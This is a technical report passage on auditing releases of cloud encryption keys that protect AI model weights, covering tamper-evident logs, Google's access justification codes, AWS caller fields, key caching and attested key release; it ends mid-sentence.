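The developer can protect the record from the people who administer it by using an append-only log, which reveals any change to earlier entries. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes the usual design, a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

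The log's operator can then supply two short proofs. A proof of presence shows that a given entry is in the log with a given root, and a proof of extension shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one. Both grow only logarithmically with the number of entries. For a log of 500,000 entries, a proof of presence needs about 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

These proofs are useful only if someone outside the developer keeps the old roots, because otherwise an administrator could rebuild the whole tree from edited entries. A witness, such as an auditor or an insurer, could receive the latest root every minute, check the proof that the new tree extends the old one, and sign the root. An administrator could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without being caught. The witness sees only hashes, so it learns nothing about the models or the staff who use them.

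The operator can still deceive readers in two ways, which Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues call split view and rollback in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). In a split view, the operator maintains two logs and shows a different one to each reader. In a rollback, the operator presents an old but valid version. Readers can catch both by comparing roots with each other or with independent witnesses. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) proposes keeping copies of the log on several separately controlled systems. A reader queries them all and checks that the answers match, which works as long as at least one system is honest.

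### Accountable decryption

An append-only log preserves what someone has entered, but it can't force anyone to make an entry. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, proposed a way to do that: a hardware device holds the decryption key and refuses to use it without proof that the request is already in the log. The device remembers the last root it saw. A decryption then takes four steps:

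1. The requester asks the device for its last root.
2. The requester adds the decryption request to the log, which produces a new root.
3. The requester obtains a proof that the request is in the new log and a proof that the new log extends the old one.
4. The device checks both proofs, decrypts the data and remembers the new root.

The operator could still split the log, showing one version to the device and another to the data's owner. In Ryan's design, the device therefore signs its current root together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. The owner can check that this fresh root is consistent with the log she sees. If the operator denies her access to the log or the device, she should assume that someone has decrypted her data.

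In a developer's key service, the HSM that holds the external key could serve as Ryan's device. An administrator could then neither use the key without creating a log entry nor delete that entry unnoticed. The developer could build this without the provider's help, because the provider sees only the key service's responses. An auditor would also want evidence that the HSM follows the rule. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service that publishes its software and access policies to a public log, so that anyone can trace them back to the source code.

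Relying on one device is risky, and Ryan suggests that a coalition of reputable companies could manufacture it. Cheval and colleagues instead divide the key among several trustees, a set number of whom must cooperate to decrypt. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that if someone learns an encrypted secret, its owner will find the decryption request in the log, provided she can read and verify the log. The proof assumes that the trustees follow the rules, but Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) point out that trustees who collude can decrypt data without being detected. They propose a form of encryption in which decrypting always produces evidence against those who did it. Dividing a key is easier with public-key encryption than with AES, so it would suit Azure's interface, which accepts RSA, better than AWS's.

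Writing the log entry before decrypting need not be slow. In *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built PORTEX, which uses a protected area of a processor as the trustee. With 300,000 entries in the log, a decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds. Shiina and colleagues tested a related rule that required AI agents to record any user data before sending it to an outside service. This added 0.44% to the time taken on a set of tasks with frequent outside calls.

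PORTEX is also designed for the case where an attacker has compromised the protected hardware. Inspectors pose as ordinary users, request keys and check whether the log shows their requests. This catches a trustee that hides those requests, but the inspectors have only some chance of detecting a key that the trustee secretly makes for someone else.

Li and colleagues also define two goals for such systems. Non-repudiation means that someone who decrypts data improperly can't escape detection and punishment, and non-frameability means that nobody can frame an honest party for an improper decryption. AWS's shared secret doesn't provide non-frameability, because the developer could use it to frame AWS. In PORTEX, each requester signs with its own private key, and the log records the signature. A developer can't add this protection alone, because AWS would have to start signing its requests with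 its own private key.

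## Whether the stated reason for a release can be believed

A record of key releases can be complete and unaltered and still be misleading, because the provider fills in who made each request and why. Premise 3 is that these details are true. Only Google is known to send a reason. Its access justifications are good evidence of what Google's staff do openly, but weak evidence against anyone who can impersonate the developer.

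### How a reason reaches the key manager

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, Google's systems generate a code for every cryptographic operation that involves an enrolled key. A Google patent application gives a detailed account of the checks along the way. Valente, Jones and Lee (2022), in *Access Sovereignty*, describe this sequence:

1. A person or program that wants a customer's data sends a request to a gateway in the provider's cloud, with a justification and credentials.
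2. The gateway refuses the request if the justification is missing.
3. It checks that the justification has the right data structure and that the credentials are valid.
4. It forwards the justification and the credentials to the customer's key service.
5. The key service compares both with the customer's policy and grants or denies access.

The product may differ from the patent application. In the application, for example, the key service can return the key itself, whereas Google's external keys stay outside Google. In the third step, the gateway validates a justification by checking that it is well formed and that the requester is allowed to make the request. It doesn't compare the stated reason with what the requester is doing.

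The key manager applies the developer's policy. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes how an administrator lists the client accounts that may use the keys and the reason codes that the key manager should accept. Each client is a Google service account, not a person. In a talk from around the time of the launch, published by Fortanix as a transcript, Google's Il-Sung Lee explained that the key manager authorises Google's KMS as a whole, so an analyst who queries the data needs no permission from the key manager. Google's request therefore includes a reason but apparently not the name of the user who prompted it.

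Developers should decide for themselves which justification codes to accept instead of copying an example policy. The sample policy from Thales accepts nine of Google's twelve codes, including those for legal demands and for Google's own reviews of customer data.

It also matters who enforces the policy. If Google's KMS does, Google's software decides whether Google's own reason is acceptable. In some packages, only the external key manager enforces the policy, which suits a developer who wants evidence about Google. Google's audit log also records the justification code, but according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, it does so only after the operation, so nobody can use that entry to refuse a request.

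### What each code means and what refusing it breaks

The table groups the ordinary codes by meaning, using the definitions in Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*. Two other codes, which begin with `MODIFIED_`, are variants of the first two.

| Group | Code | What it covers | What refusing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer access | `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | The developer's account uses data that its permissions allow, including side effects such as logging | The service stops working |
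| Automated system work | `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` | Indexing, caching, backups, key health checks | The service stops working |
| Support | `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` | Google's staff work on a ticket that the developer opened | Google can't resolve the rare tickets that require sensitive data |
| Support | `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE` | Google's staff debug a complex problem, repair storage or offer proactive support | Lower reliability, and Google has more trouble recovering from outages |
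| Provider review | `GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW` | Google investigates security, fraud, abuse or compliance | Google can't complete reviews that need the stored data |
| Legal demand | `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` | Google responds to legal process, including the customer's own | Google can't decrypt the stored data in response |
| Production alert | `GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT` | Google's staff check whether an outage affects the customer, or restore data | Probably slower recovery |
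| No precise reason | `REASON_NOT_EXPECTED`, `REASON_UNSPECIFIED`, `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` | Unsupported services, bugs and internal faults | Possible outages |

A developer can refuse all access by Google's staff and keep its service running. In the talk from around the time of the launch, Valente called this a valid policy, though it would make support harder to get. In the demonstration, the key manager denied access to a highly privileged support engineer until the customer changed the policy.

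Under such a policy, nearly every release will carry the code for customer access or the one for system work, but the distinction between them isn't always clear. If the developer has Google manage a group of servers, Google labels the management operations as system work. If the weights are on those servers' disks, the developer may therefore see its own servers start up under a code that looks like Google's internal maintenance. Google says that accesses with this code always serve a customer's workload, and that the software managing such groups can't see unencrypted data. The developer can't confirm either statement from the record.

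### The seven days after Google intervenes

Google's administrators can reset the account that has root access to a customer's organisation. This is useful when a customer has locked itself out, but whoever controls the account after the reset can log in as the developer and read its data. The justification code would then be `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS`, and the log entry would look routine.

The modified codes address this problem. Google uses `MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` or `MODIFIED_GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` instead of the ordinary code if either of two things happened in the previous seven days:

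- A Google administrator reset the organisation's root-access account.
- An emergency access operation started by Google touched a resource in the same project or folder as the data.

The first condition applies to the whole organisation rather than to one login, so if the developer's servers read the weights during that week, their requests should also carry the modified code. The developer can then learn of the reset even if the intruder does nothing at first.

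After seven days, the codes return to normal. An intruder who still controls the account then looks like any other customer, so the developer should investigate an unexplained modified code at once.

Refusing the modified codes outright is risky. If the developer had lost its administrator account and asked Google to reset it, this policy would stop the developer's own servers from reading the weights for the next week. It seems better to raise an alarm at the first modified code and refuse further requests only if nobody can explain the intervention.

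### Codes that leave the reason open

Some codes don't show which kind of access took place. Google sends `REASON_NOT_EXPECTED` when a service involved in the request has not fully adopted access justifications. `REASON_UNSPECIFIED` means that no justification is available, perhaps because of a bug or a temporary error, and some logs show this code as a blank.

The code `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` creates the largest gap in a policy, because Google recommends that customers allow it. Google uses it when an internal fault prevents its systems from generating a more precise code. The request can then be access by the developer's account, automated work, support the developer asked for, or support Google started to protect reliability. Both kinds of support can involve Google's staff.

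If the developer refuses `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` and `GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT` but follows Google's advice on the imprecise code, an engineer's request that the policy would normally block can get through during a fault. The record will still contain the release, but the developer can't tell from the code whether a server or a person caused it. Google's definition of the code doesn't include legal demands or reviews of customer data, so neither should appear under it.

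Google's advice is nevertheless reasonable. If the developer refused this code, a fault in Google's labelling could stop a whole fleet from loading its model. Google promises to start fixing such faults immediately, so they should not last long. A developer who allows the code can still treat each appearance as an incident and ask Google for an explanation.

The choice of cloud services affects how often this happens. According to Google Cloud's *Supported services*, Google can reliably generate access justifications only if every service involved in a request fully supports them, including services that don't store the customer's encrypted data. If the developer can't avoid an unsupported service, it has to allow all three imprecise codes or risk outages.

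### Where access justifications are available

Access justifications work only with Assured Workloads, a Google product that applies packages of compliance controls to a customer's projects. Some packages only record the justification codes in Google's audit log, others let the customer set a policy, and certain "sovereign" packages let an external key manager enforce that policy on its own. Google Cloud lists two makers of key managers that support the codes, Fortanix and Thales.

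Partner companies run some of these packages: T-Systems in Germany, S3NS in France, PSN in Italy and CNTXT in Saudi Arabia. Google Cloud's *Scope of Data Boundary by Partners Solutions* lists the compatible services, which include Cloud Storage, virtual machines, their disks and Google's Kubernetes service. The list doesn't include Vertex AI or Managed Lustre, although both support external keys. A developer who trains or runs models on either should ask which codes its requests will carry. A few features of virtual machines and disks are exempt from access justifications.

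### AWS names a caller but gives no reason

A request from AWS has no reason code, so only the caller field can indicate why it was made. If that field contains only "AWS Internal", the request could be for routine maintenance, an employee's work or a court order.

Even when a request names a person, the name is only AWS's account of who called, and the signature on the request doesn't show that AWS identified the caller correctly. The name can also belong to a role that many people and programs use. AWS says it may add a `SourceIdentity` field, which could help link the use of a role to an employee.

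In an investigation, a caller's name is most useful if someone misused one of the developer's accounts, and a reason code is most useful if the provider's staff read the data. A request could carry both, and Valente, Jones and Lee's patent application describes sending a user identifier with the justification.

### Four cases

The following table gives the most likely entry in four situations. The AWS column assumes that a comparable event happened there.

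| Situation | Google's code | Is the code accurate? | AWS's caller field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the developer's stolen credentials | `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | Yes, by Google's definition, but it misleads | The stolen account |
| Someone uses an administrator account that Google has reset | `MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` for seven days, then the ordinary code | Yes, and the first word is a warning | The administrator account, without a warning |
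| The provider answers a legal demand | `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` | Yes, if Google follows its own definition | Probably a service name or "AWS Internal" |
| A compromised provider system labels its request as customer access | `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | No | Any name the intruder chooses |

Google's definition depends on whose account was used, not on who used it, so the code wouldn't reveal that someone had stolen the credentials. Bryce Buffaloe, a Google product manager, suggests in GCP Podcast's *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney* that customers could use these controls after a break-in to cut off access from outside the cloud. This would limit the damage, but only once the developer knew about the theft. AWS's entry is more helpful than Google's code because it at least identifies the account to investigate.

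When an administrator's account has been reset, the modified code warns the developer without anyone at Google having to choose to send a warning. But this works only if Google's systems register the reset. If an intruder changed the account's password in a way those systems don't count as a reset, the ordinary code would appear.

Buffaloe says that in a legal seizure Google would have to send the customer a request with a justification, and the customer could refuse the request. Google's *Transparency Report* says the company advises governments to approach the customer first.

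Google's definitions of the reason codes contain no exception for secrecy orders. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* states that Google writes no entry in Access Transparency, its log of staff access to customer data, when the law forbids it to notify the customer. Under a secrecy order, sending the true code would alert the developer, and sending a false one would break Google's promise. Google could also hand over only encrypted data, or wait until it could read the data without a new release. A developer should ask Google in writing which of these it would do.

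If an intruder compromised the provider's system and sent a request with valid credentials and a well-formed justification, the patent's validation step wouldn't catch it. Comparing the release record with Google's audit log wouldn't help either, since both would probably contain the same false justification code.

The developer's best evidence would be its own deployment schedule. If the record shows 500 key releases for a checkpoint when no server was starting, they need an explanation, whatever justification code they carry. But an intruder could wait for a genuine restart and request the key then, when the request would be hard to distinguish from the real ones.

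The code for customer access is weak evidence because an intruder would choose it too. If 90% of legitimate requests carry this code and a thief's requests always do, seeing it multiplies the odds of theft by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The codes for legal demands and Google's reviews are more credible because a thief has little reason to choose a code that attracts attention and that many policies reject.

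### Google's case for believing the codes

Google's case starts with the integrity commitment that Valente announced in 2019. At the talk that Fortanix published, an audience member asked why a customer who didn't trust Google should trust its reasons. Valente replied that Google was committing not to circumvent the controls and to ensure the justifications were true. He added that Google could do nothing more for a customer who still didn't trust it.

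A public promise has some value because breaking it would expose Google to legal claims and the loss of customers. In the patent application, Valente and colleagues write that a provider could also back the requests it has validated with legal assurances, guarantees or indemnification (a promise to cover the customer's losses). That would give the provider a direct financial reason to keep the codes accurate. The application presents this only as an option, so a developer who wants it should ask for it in the contract. Valente said at the talk that customers would learn more about the commitment when they joined the service.

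The application also describes a chain of custody meant to preserve the justification as it passes between programs. A decryption request can go through several internal services before it reaches the key manager, and any of them might otherwise replace the original reason.

Google's internal controls make it hard for one employee to send a false reason. Suppose an engineer wants to read the weights by pretending that the developer asked for help. As Google Cloud (2025) describes the process, the engineer has no access by default and must sign in from a trusted device with a hardware security key. Google's tools then evaluate the justification, the engineer's role and the context, and another employee has to approve the access. According to Valente, Google's systems also automatically check that the customer opened the support ticket. The developer can check this too if it receives the ticket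 number.

The engineer might instead try to change the software that produces the codes. Google requires production software to be reviewed and approved before deployment, through a system called Binary Authorization for Borg, and a central security team monitors exceptions. Only Google's legal team can generate a valid justification for a legal demand. A dishonest employee would therefore need to deceive or recruit colleagues, or find flaws in several controls.

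Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* says that staff access requires a business justification "with some exceptions". In an emergency, Google's staff can override Access Approval, a feature that normally lets the customer approve or refuse each access by staff. An external key limits the effect of that override, because the key manager can still refuse to release a key for stored data and the emergency operation triggers the modified codes for a week.

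Customers can also sign their approvals with a key that they hold outside Google. *Implement Signed Access Approval in Google Cloud External Key Manager* (Woolery-Price, 2022) presents this as a defence against rogue insiders and people who impersonate a user. The signing request includes the justification, so the customer can keep a copy of what Google told it before the access, which is useful evidence if the stated reason later proves false. But the signature would offer no protection against an intruder who poses as the customer, because that intruder wouldn't request approval for access by Google's staff.

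### What independent auditors have checked

Google Cloud's *SOC 2* names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its independent auditors. SOC 2 is a standard report on a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period. A Type II report could cover the systems that produce access justifications, but the developer would have to read it to find out.

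A general audit of staff access would not test premise 3 directly. To do that, auditors would need to sample key releases, find out what caused each one and compare the cause with the justification code. There seems to be no published audit of this kind. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask Google to commission one and to include requests labelled as customer access, since an intruder would imitate these.

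Partners provide some outside scrutiny. Seth Denney, Google's technical lead for access justifications, told the GCP Podcast that European partners can audit Google on their customers' behalf, and that Thales had vetted the product in extensive discussions. Thales has the expertise to ask good questions, but its endorsement isn't fully independent because it sells a key manager for the service and is behind S3NS, the French partner.

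### Is the provider only vouching for itself?

The obvious objection to access justifications is that Google generates the reason, checks it and promises that it is true. Lee answered at the talk that external keys require two independent parties to cooperate before anyone can break the system. This is a good argument for external keys, but it doesn't make the reasons more reliable, because Google alone writes them. Lee also accepted that customers still have to trust Google to some extent.

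Someone would have to subvert more systems and people to give a false reason than to gain unrecorded access in an ordinary cloud. This argument for believing the stated reason is convincing when the suspect is a single employee, who would have to get past the approval process, the ticket check and the review of production code, while leaving traces in logs that other teams monitor.

The reply is less convincing when the suspect is a state that has broken into the provider. In the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, the attackers got in with forged tokens and didn't need to corrupt the systems that accepted them. If someone forged a Google customer's identity in a similar way, the software that generates access justifications could work as designed and still produce `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS`. The attacker would need to get past only the system that identifies users, because every later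 system would repeat its error.

Internal controls also offer little protection if a government can compel the company itself. Staff would then be following lawful instructions, with the legal team's approval, and wouldn't need to evade their colleagues.

Denney says access justifications suit customers who trust Google's code but not its employees' day-to-day conduct. For customers who don't trust the provider at all, Denney suggests cryptographically isolated virtual machines. A developer who fears that a state is operating inside the provider's systems is closer to the second group, and shouldn't treat a routine justification code as evidence that a release was legitimate.

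## What can be read without a new entry in the record

The key service releases the key but takes no part in reading the weights. Cloud services save time and money by using one release for many reads, and a server that has loaded a model can use the weights for months without needing a key again. Premise 4, that nobody can read anything without a new release, is therefore false in ordinary operation.

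This is consistent with Google Cloud's statement that access justifications govern only the transition from data at rest (data in storage) to data in use (data that software is working on). Google says it protects data in use by other means.

How much someone can read for each entry in the record depends on where an unencrypted key or unencrypted weights remain after the key service has handled the request. The first opportunity to read without a new entry comes at upload.

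### Keys kept from the upload or an earlier read

Anyone who copies the unencrypted weights or data keys during the upload never needs a release, so the record shows only 500 encryptions. *Akeso* (Herwig, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2025), a design for cloud storage, describes this as a general weakness of customer-managed keys, because the cloud always generates the data key and each request exposes it.

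Later reads expose the data key again. AWS says that when a service caches data keys, a cached key keeps working until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource, even if the customer has cut off the external key.

Replacing the external key doesn't make a stolen data key useless, because the contents of existing objects aren't re-encrypted. The developer would have to re-encrypt them with a new data key, and even that fails if the thief kept a copy of the old encrypted version.

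With Akeso, the customer's machines encrypt the data before upload, using keys that the storage service never receives. For a 10 TB bucket (a container for stored objects) and one key change a month, Herwig and colleagues report a monthly cost 1.7% to 14.4% higher than that of three ordinary arrangements. Akeso works well for a company that decrypts its data on its own premises, but an AI developer has to decrypt its weights on the provider's servers, so the unencrypted key would still appear on the provider's hardware.

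The developer's own engineers can also create this gap. AWS suggests that customers who exceed the limit on requests for new data keys use software that caches and reuses the keys. Each reuse then bypasses the key service.

### Disks that stay mounted

Reusing the data key is normal for virtual machине disks. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* explains that when a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a server, AWS's virtual machine service sends KMS a request to decrypt the disk's data key. The plain key then stays in the memory of AWS's Nitro hardware, which encrypts everything that passes between the server and the disk. Whether the server reads a 2 TB checkpoint from the disk once or ten thousand times, the release record will contain one entry.

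A thief who logs in to a running server can therefore copy the weights from its disk without causing a release, although moving the disk to another server does cause one. According to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, AWS removes the data key from the Nitro hardware when the customer detaches the disk, and needs KMS to decrypt it again at the next attachment. So the release record shows when someone attached a disk, but not what anyone read from it afterwards.

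Google makes some exceptions for its virtual machines. In September 2025, Google Cloud listed three features that are exempt from access justifications when customers manage their own keys:

- Local SSDs, which are fast drives inside the physical machine that runs the server.
- Automatic restart, which brings a virtual machine back after a failure.
- Machine image operations, which save or use a copy of an entire virtual machine.

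A local SSD is an obvious place for a working copy of a checkpoint, because the server can reload the model from it quickly. A machine image could contain the weights if they were on one of the server's disks. It is unclear from Google's list whether these features use the external key without sending a reason or don't use it at all. The developer can find out by trying each one on a test server and looking for an entry in the release record.

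### One key for a whole bucket

Reads from object storage can come much closer to premise 4. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* gives the current rules for S3, AWS's object storage. Without Bucket Keys, each object has its own data key, and S3 calls KMS every time it receives a request for the object. A single read can therefore produce more than one entry. Software that downloads a 4 GB object in 40 pieces of 100 MB makes 40 requests, which should cause 40 releases.

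AWS charges for requests to KMS, so it offers S3 Bucket Keys as a cheaper alternative. S3 gets one bucket-level key from KMS, keeps it for a limited time and uses it to create the data keys for individual objects. Bucket Keys also work with external key stores. Later requests that use the bucket-level key don't go to KMS and aren't checked against the key's policy, so the developer's key service can't record or refuse those reads.

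The remaining entries also contain less information. Without bucket keys, S3 ties each data key to its object's name, and that name could reach the key service in the request's additional authenticated data. With bucket keys, S3 uses the bucket's name instead. CloudTrail's entries for KMS change in the same way, so comparing the two logs doesn't recover the object's name.

S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester, so the number of entries depends on what AWS counts as a separate requester. Every temporary login used to count as one. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* announced that logins would share a key if they came from the same role (a set of permissions that many programs can use) and had the same restrictions. In the workloads that AWS examined, the reduction in KMS requests rose from 55% to as much as 99%.

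If the developer's fleet saw the same reductions, its 500,000 object reads would have caused 225,000 releases before the change and 5,000 after it. AWS made the change automatically, including for existing objects. A developer who watches entry counts for signs of theft could have mistaken the drop in entries for a fall in use.

The change also makes a thief harder to spot in the record. If all 1,000 servers use the same role, AWS treats them as one requester. A thief with that role's credentials would count as the same requester and could read all 500 objects without causing a new entry while S3 still has the bucket-level key. A thief using a different role or account would cause at least one new entry.

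AWS recommends bucket keys to customers whose compliance rules require them to control their encryption keys. This makes sense if the customer only has to show that it controls the keys, but a developer who wants a record of reads should leave bucket keys off. It should also check the setting on each object, which S3 reports on request, because whoever uploads an object can override the bucket's setting.

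Google Cloud Storage lets customers set a default key for a bucket, but this is a wrapping key, not a shared data key. Google describes nothing like S3's bucket-level key. Encryption and decryption with external keys count against a quota, which suggests that reads normally lead to requests, but Google doesn't promise one request per read. The developer can measure this by reading each of its 500 objects once and counting the new entries.

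Some releases in Cloud Storage may not involve reading weights. Google uses the customer's key to encrypt each object's checksums as well as its contents. Some tools, including Google's command-line tool, fetch those checksums separately for each object when they list a bucket, so listing the checkpoint could add 500 entries to the record. But Google encrypts the objects' names and most other metadata with its own keys, so someone with the right permissions can list the object names or delete the checkpoint without using the external key.

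### Weights in memory and in other files

Once the fleet has started, the unencrypted weights are in the memory of its servers and accelerators, the chips that run the model. An intruder with enough control over one server can copy them without a new key release, and the most recent release on record may be months old.

Columbia University describes CleanOS, a 2012 operating system for mobile devices that encrypts sensitive data in memory when it has gone unused for a while. This would do little to protect the weights of a model in service, because the model uses them continually to produce output.

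A server can also write the weights to a new file, which engineers often have good reason to do, such as to convert a checkpoint to a smaller format. One server could read the 500 objects and pass them to the other 999 servers, which would reduce the entries made when the servers start from 500,000 to 500. Reading these copies doesn't involve the external key unless the developer encrypts the copies under it too.

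Google Cloud lets customers restrict which encryption methods new objects in a bucket may use, which can stop an engineer from accidentally saving an unprotected copy there. A thief can still send the weights to a machine outside the developer's control and run the model there indefinitely without creating another entry in the record.

### What the number of entries reveals

The table compares one start of the fleet with one theft of the full checkpoint. For object storage, it assumes that each server downloads each object in a single request.

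| Where the servers get the weights | Entries when the fleet starts | Entries that a thief adds | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object storage, with a data key for each object | 500,000 | 500 | When someone fetched objects, and how many |
| A mounted disk on each server | 1,000 | None on a running server, or one if the thief attaches the disk elsewhere | When someone attached a disk |
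| Object storage, with a shared bucket key | 5,000 after a 99% reduction, or possibly just one | None with the fleet's role while S3 has the key, or at least one with another role | That a role has started to read from the bucket |
| Memory of a running server | None | None | Nothing |

Separate data keys give the developer the most information, but a thief who copies the weights while the fleet is starting adds only 0.1% to the total number of entries. If every start produced exactly 500,000 entries, the developer would notice 500,500. But servers repeat failed reads, and if the share of repeated reads varies between 0.1% and 0.3%, they add between 500 and 1,500 entries to each start. The developer could easily mistake the theft for repeated reads caused by network problems.

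The theft would be easier to find at AWS if each server had its own role, because each request there includes the caller's identity. Each server should then produce about 500 entries each time it starts. If a thief used the server's credentials to fetch the checkpoint again, that number would double. This relies on AWS identifying the caller correctly.

More entries don't always make the record more useful. With mounted disks, the developer could compare each of the 1,000 entries with a planned attachment, and a single unexplained entry would be a reason to investigate. But that would reveal only a thief who moved a disk, not one who copied the weights from a running server.

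### Keypad: measuring the cost of reusing keys

Caching makes any record based on key requests less accurate, and researchers measured this effect years before cloud providers offered external keys. *Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) presents a file system for laptops and USB sticks that tells the owner which files someone may have opened after a theft.

Keypad uses envelope encryption. Each file has its own wrapping key, which is stored on a remote server. The laptop has to fetch that key to open the file, and the server logs the file's identifier and the time before it responds.

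Another server keeps the file names so that the owner can interpret the identifiers. If different companies run the two servers, neither company learns both the names of the files and when the owner uses them. If the owner renames a file, Keypad allows about a second of further use and then locks the file until the new name is on the server. A thief therefore can't hide what a file is by blocking the update or sending a false name.

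A strict version of premise 4 would require a key request for every read and write. Geambasu and colleagues tested Keypad by compiling the Apache web server, which involved 75,744 reads and writes. On a mobile connection with a 0.3-second delay, waiting for a key each time would take more than six hours. The same job took 112 seconds on the underlying encrypted file system, which had no remote log.

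Keypad therefore caches keys for 100 seconds before it erases them. With caching, only 486 of the reads and writes, or one in 156, involved the server. Keypad also fetches all the keys for a folder after the third time it lacks a key in that folder, which reduced the number of waits to 249. With both measures, the job took 2.8% longer on a wired local network and 4.3% longer on a wireless one than it did without the remote log. On the slow mobile connection, it still took 2.7 times as long.

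Cached keys let someone read some files without creating a new entry. When one of the researchers used Keypad for 12 days, the laptop held an average of 38 keys in memory. Someone who stole the laptop while it was running could use those keys without contacting the server. The owner must therefore assume that the thief could read any file with an entry in the 100 seconds before the theft or after it.

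Fetching keys in advance causes the opposite error, because the log includes files that nobody opened. In the researchers' three simulated thefts, false entries were 3 of 30 keys when the thief searched email, 6 of 67 when the thief looked through documents, and none of 12 when the thief inspected a browser's history and passwords. These errors are less serious because they make the owner suspect too much rather than too little.

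### A weaker premise that can hold

Keypad's owner can still draw firm conclusions from the log because she knows how long the laptop keeps a key. A developer could reason in the same way if it replaced premise 4 with a weaker version:

**Anyone who reads a stored object at time *t* uses a key that was exposed between *t* − *T* and *t*.**

Here *T* is the longest time that anyone keeps a key after an upload or release exposes it. If the record shows no uploads or releases for longer than *T*, nobody was decrypting the stored objects at the end of that period. This conclusion does not cover copies in memory or in other files.

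In Keypad, *T* is 100 seconds. For a cloud disk that stays attached for three months, *T* is three months. The developer can't calculate *T* for S3's bucket keys, because AWS says only that S3 keeps them temporarily. If a thief has saved a data key, *T* has no limit.

Keypad's conclusions also depend on the laptop's software having erased the old keys, which the owner can assume because she controls the laptop until the theft. In the cloud, the provider's software has to erase them, and the developer wants the record partly because it doesn't fully trust the provider.

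In Keypad, if a file is still in use when its key is about to expire, the laptop requests the key again and the server logs another entry. Cloud disks don't do this. If the 1,000 servers had to request their disks' keys again every 100 seconds, they would add 864,000 entries a day. The developer would then know how long each disk had been in use, but still not who had read it.

Geambasu and colleagues exclude unencrypted data in an application's memory and malicious software on a device that its owner is still using, both of which are central problems for an AI developer. For data in memory, they suggest that a cautious investigator could treat every file opened since the device last started as exposed. A developer who finds an intruder on a server should likewise treat every checkpoint loaded since the server last started as exposed.

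### The European Data Protection Board's objection

European regulators have considered a similar problem with personal data. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) Recommendations 01/2020 advise companies on sending personal data to countries where the government may have excessive powers to access it. The final version considers a cloud provider that needs unencrypted data to do its work. Where those powers apply to the data in practice, the EDPB (2021) could not envision any effective technical protection.

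The EDPB adds that encrypting data in transit and in storage is not enough "if the data importer is in possession of the cryptographic keys". For data in storage, a provider can fairly say that it doesn't possess an external key, but it still has the data keys while it reads and writes. The main objection also still applies, because the provider's server needs the plain weights to run a model, whoever holds the external key.

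The EDPB was applying EU data protection law, not ruling on how to protect model weights, but its technical argument applies to any data that a provider's machines have to process unencrypted.

The EDPB also supports using access logs in audits. It wants the logs to be tamper-proof and to separate ordinary business access from access under official orders, and it wants the recipient of the data to send them regularly to the company that exported the data. A well-protected release record with Google's reason codes could largely meet these requirements for key releases, but it wouldn't show that someone had taken data from a server's memory.

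Google Cloud responded that many of the recommendations matched its long-standing practices. Since September 2023, it has relied on the European Commission's decision that the United States adequately protects data transferred under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The decision gives customers a legal basis for sending data to the United States, but it doesn't change what Google's machines can read.

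In a white paper on international data transfers, Google Cloud (2021) lists both its External Key Manager and Confidential Computing, which encrypts data in a virtual machine's memory. The EDPB left open the possibility that new technology could let providers work without access to unencrypted data. A developer can combine the two products by having its key service verify a protected machine's software before releasing a key to it.

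## Releasing keys only to verified software

The main proposed way to protect weights in use is for the key service to release a data key only to a machine running approved software. The machine's hardware proves this with attestation, a signed statement about which software is running on it. The key service then encrypts the data key so that only that machine can read it.

The machine must also keep its memory secret, which is the purpose of confidential computing. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the provider's staff and the software that manages the physical server. Early versions had little memory and needed purpose-built programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software.

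Encryption alone can't yet replace this hardware. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), notes that running a model requires full access to its weights, and that homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, isn't mature enough for AI models.

### The exchange

Details differ between products, but a typical attested release has these steps:

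1. As the protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register that software can't rewrite. The final value is the measurement.
2. The machine generates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
3. The key service sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the temporary public key.
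5. The key service checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the developer's list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key service logs the request, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The machine decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

If *s*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of software and *H* a hash function, the register changes at each step of the start-up according to

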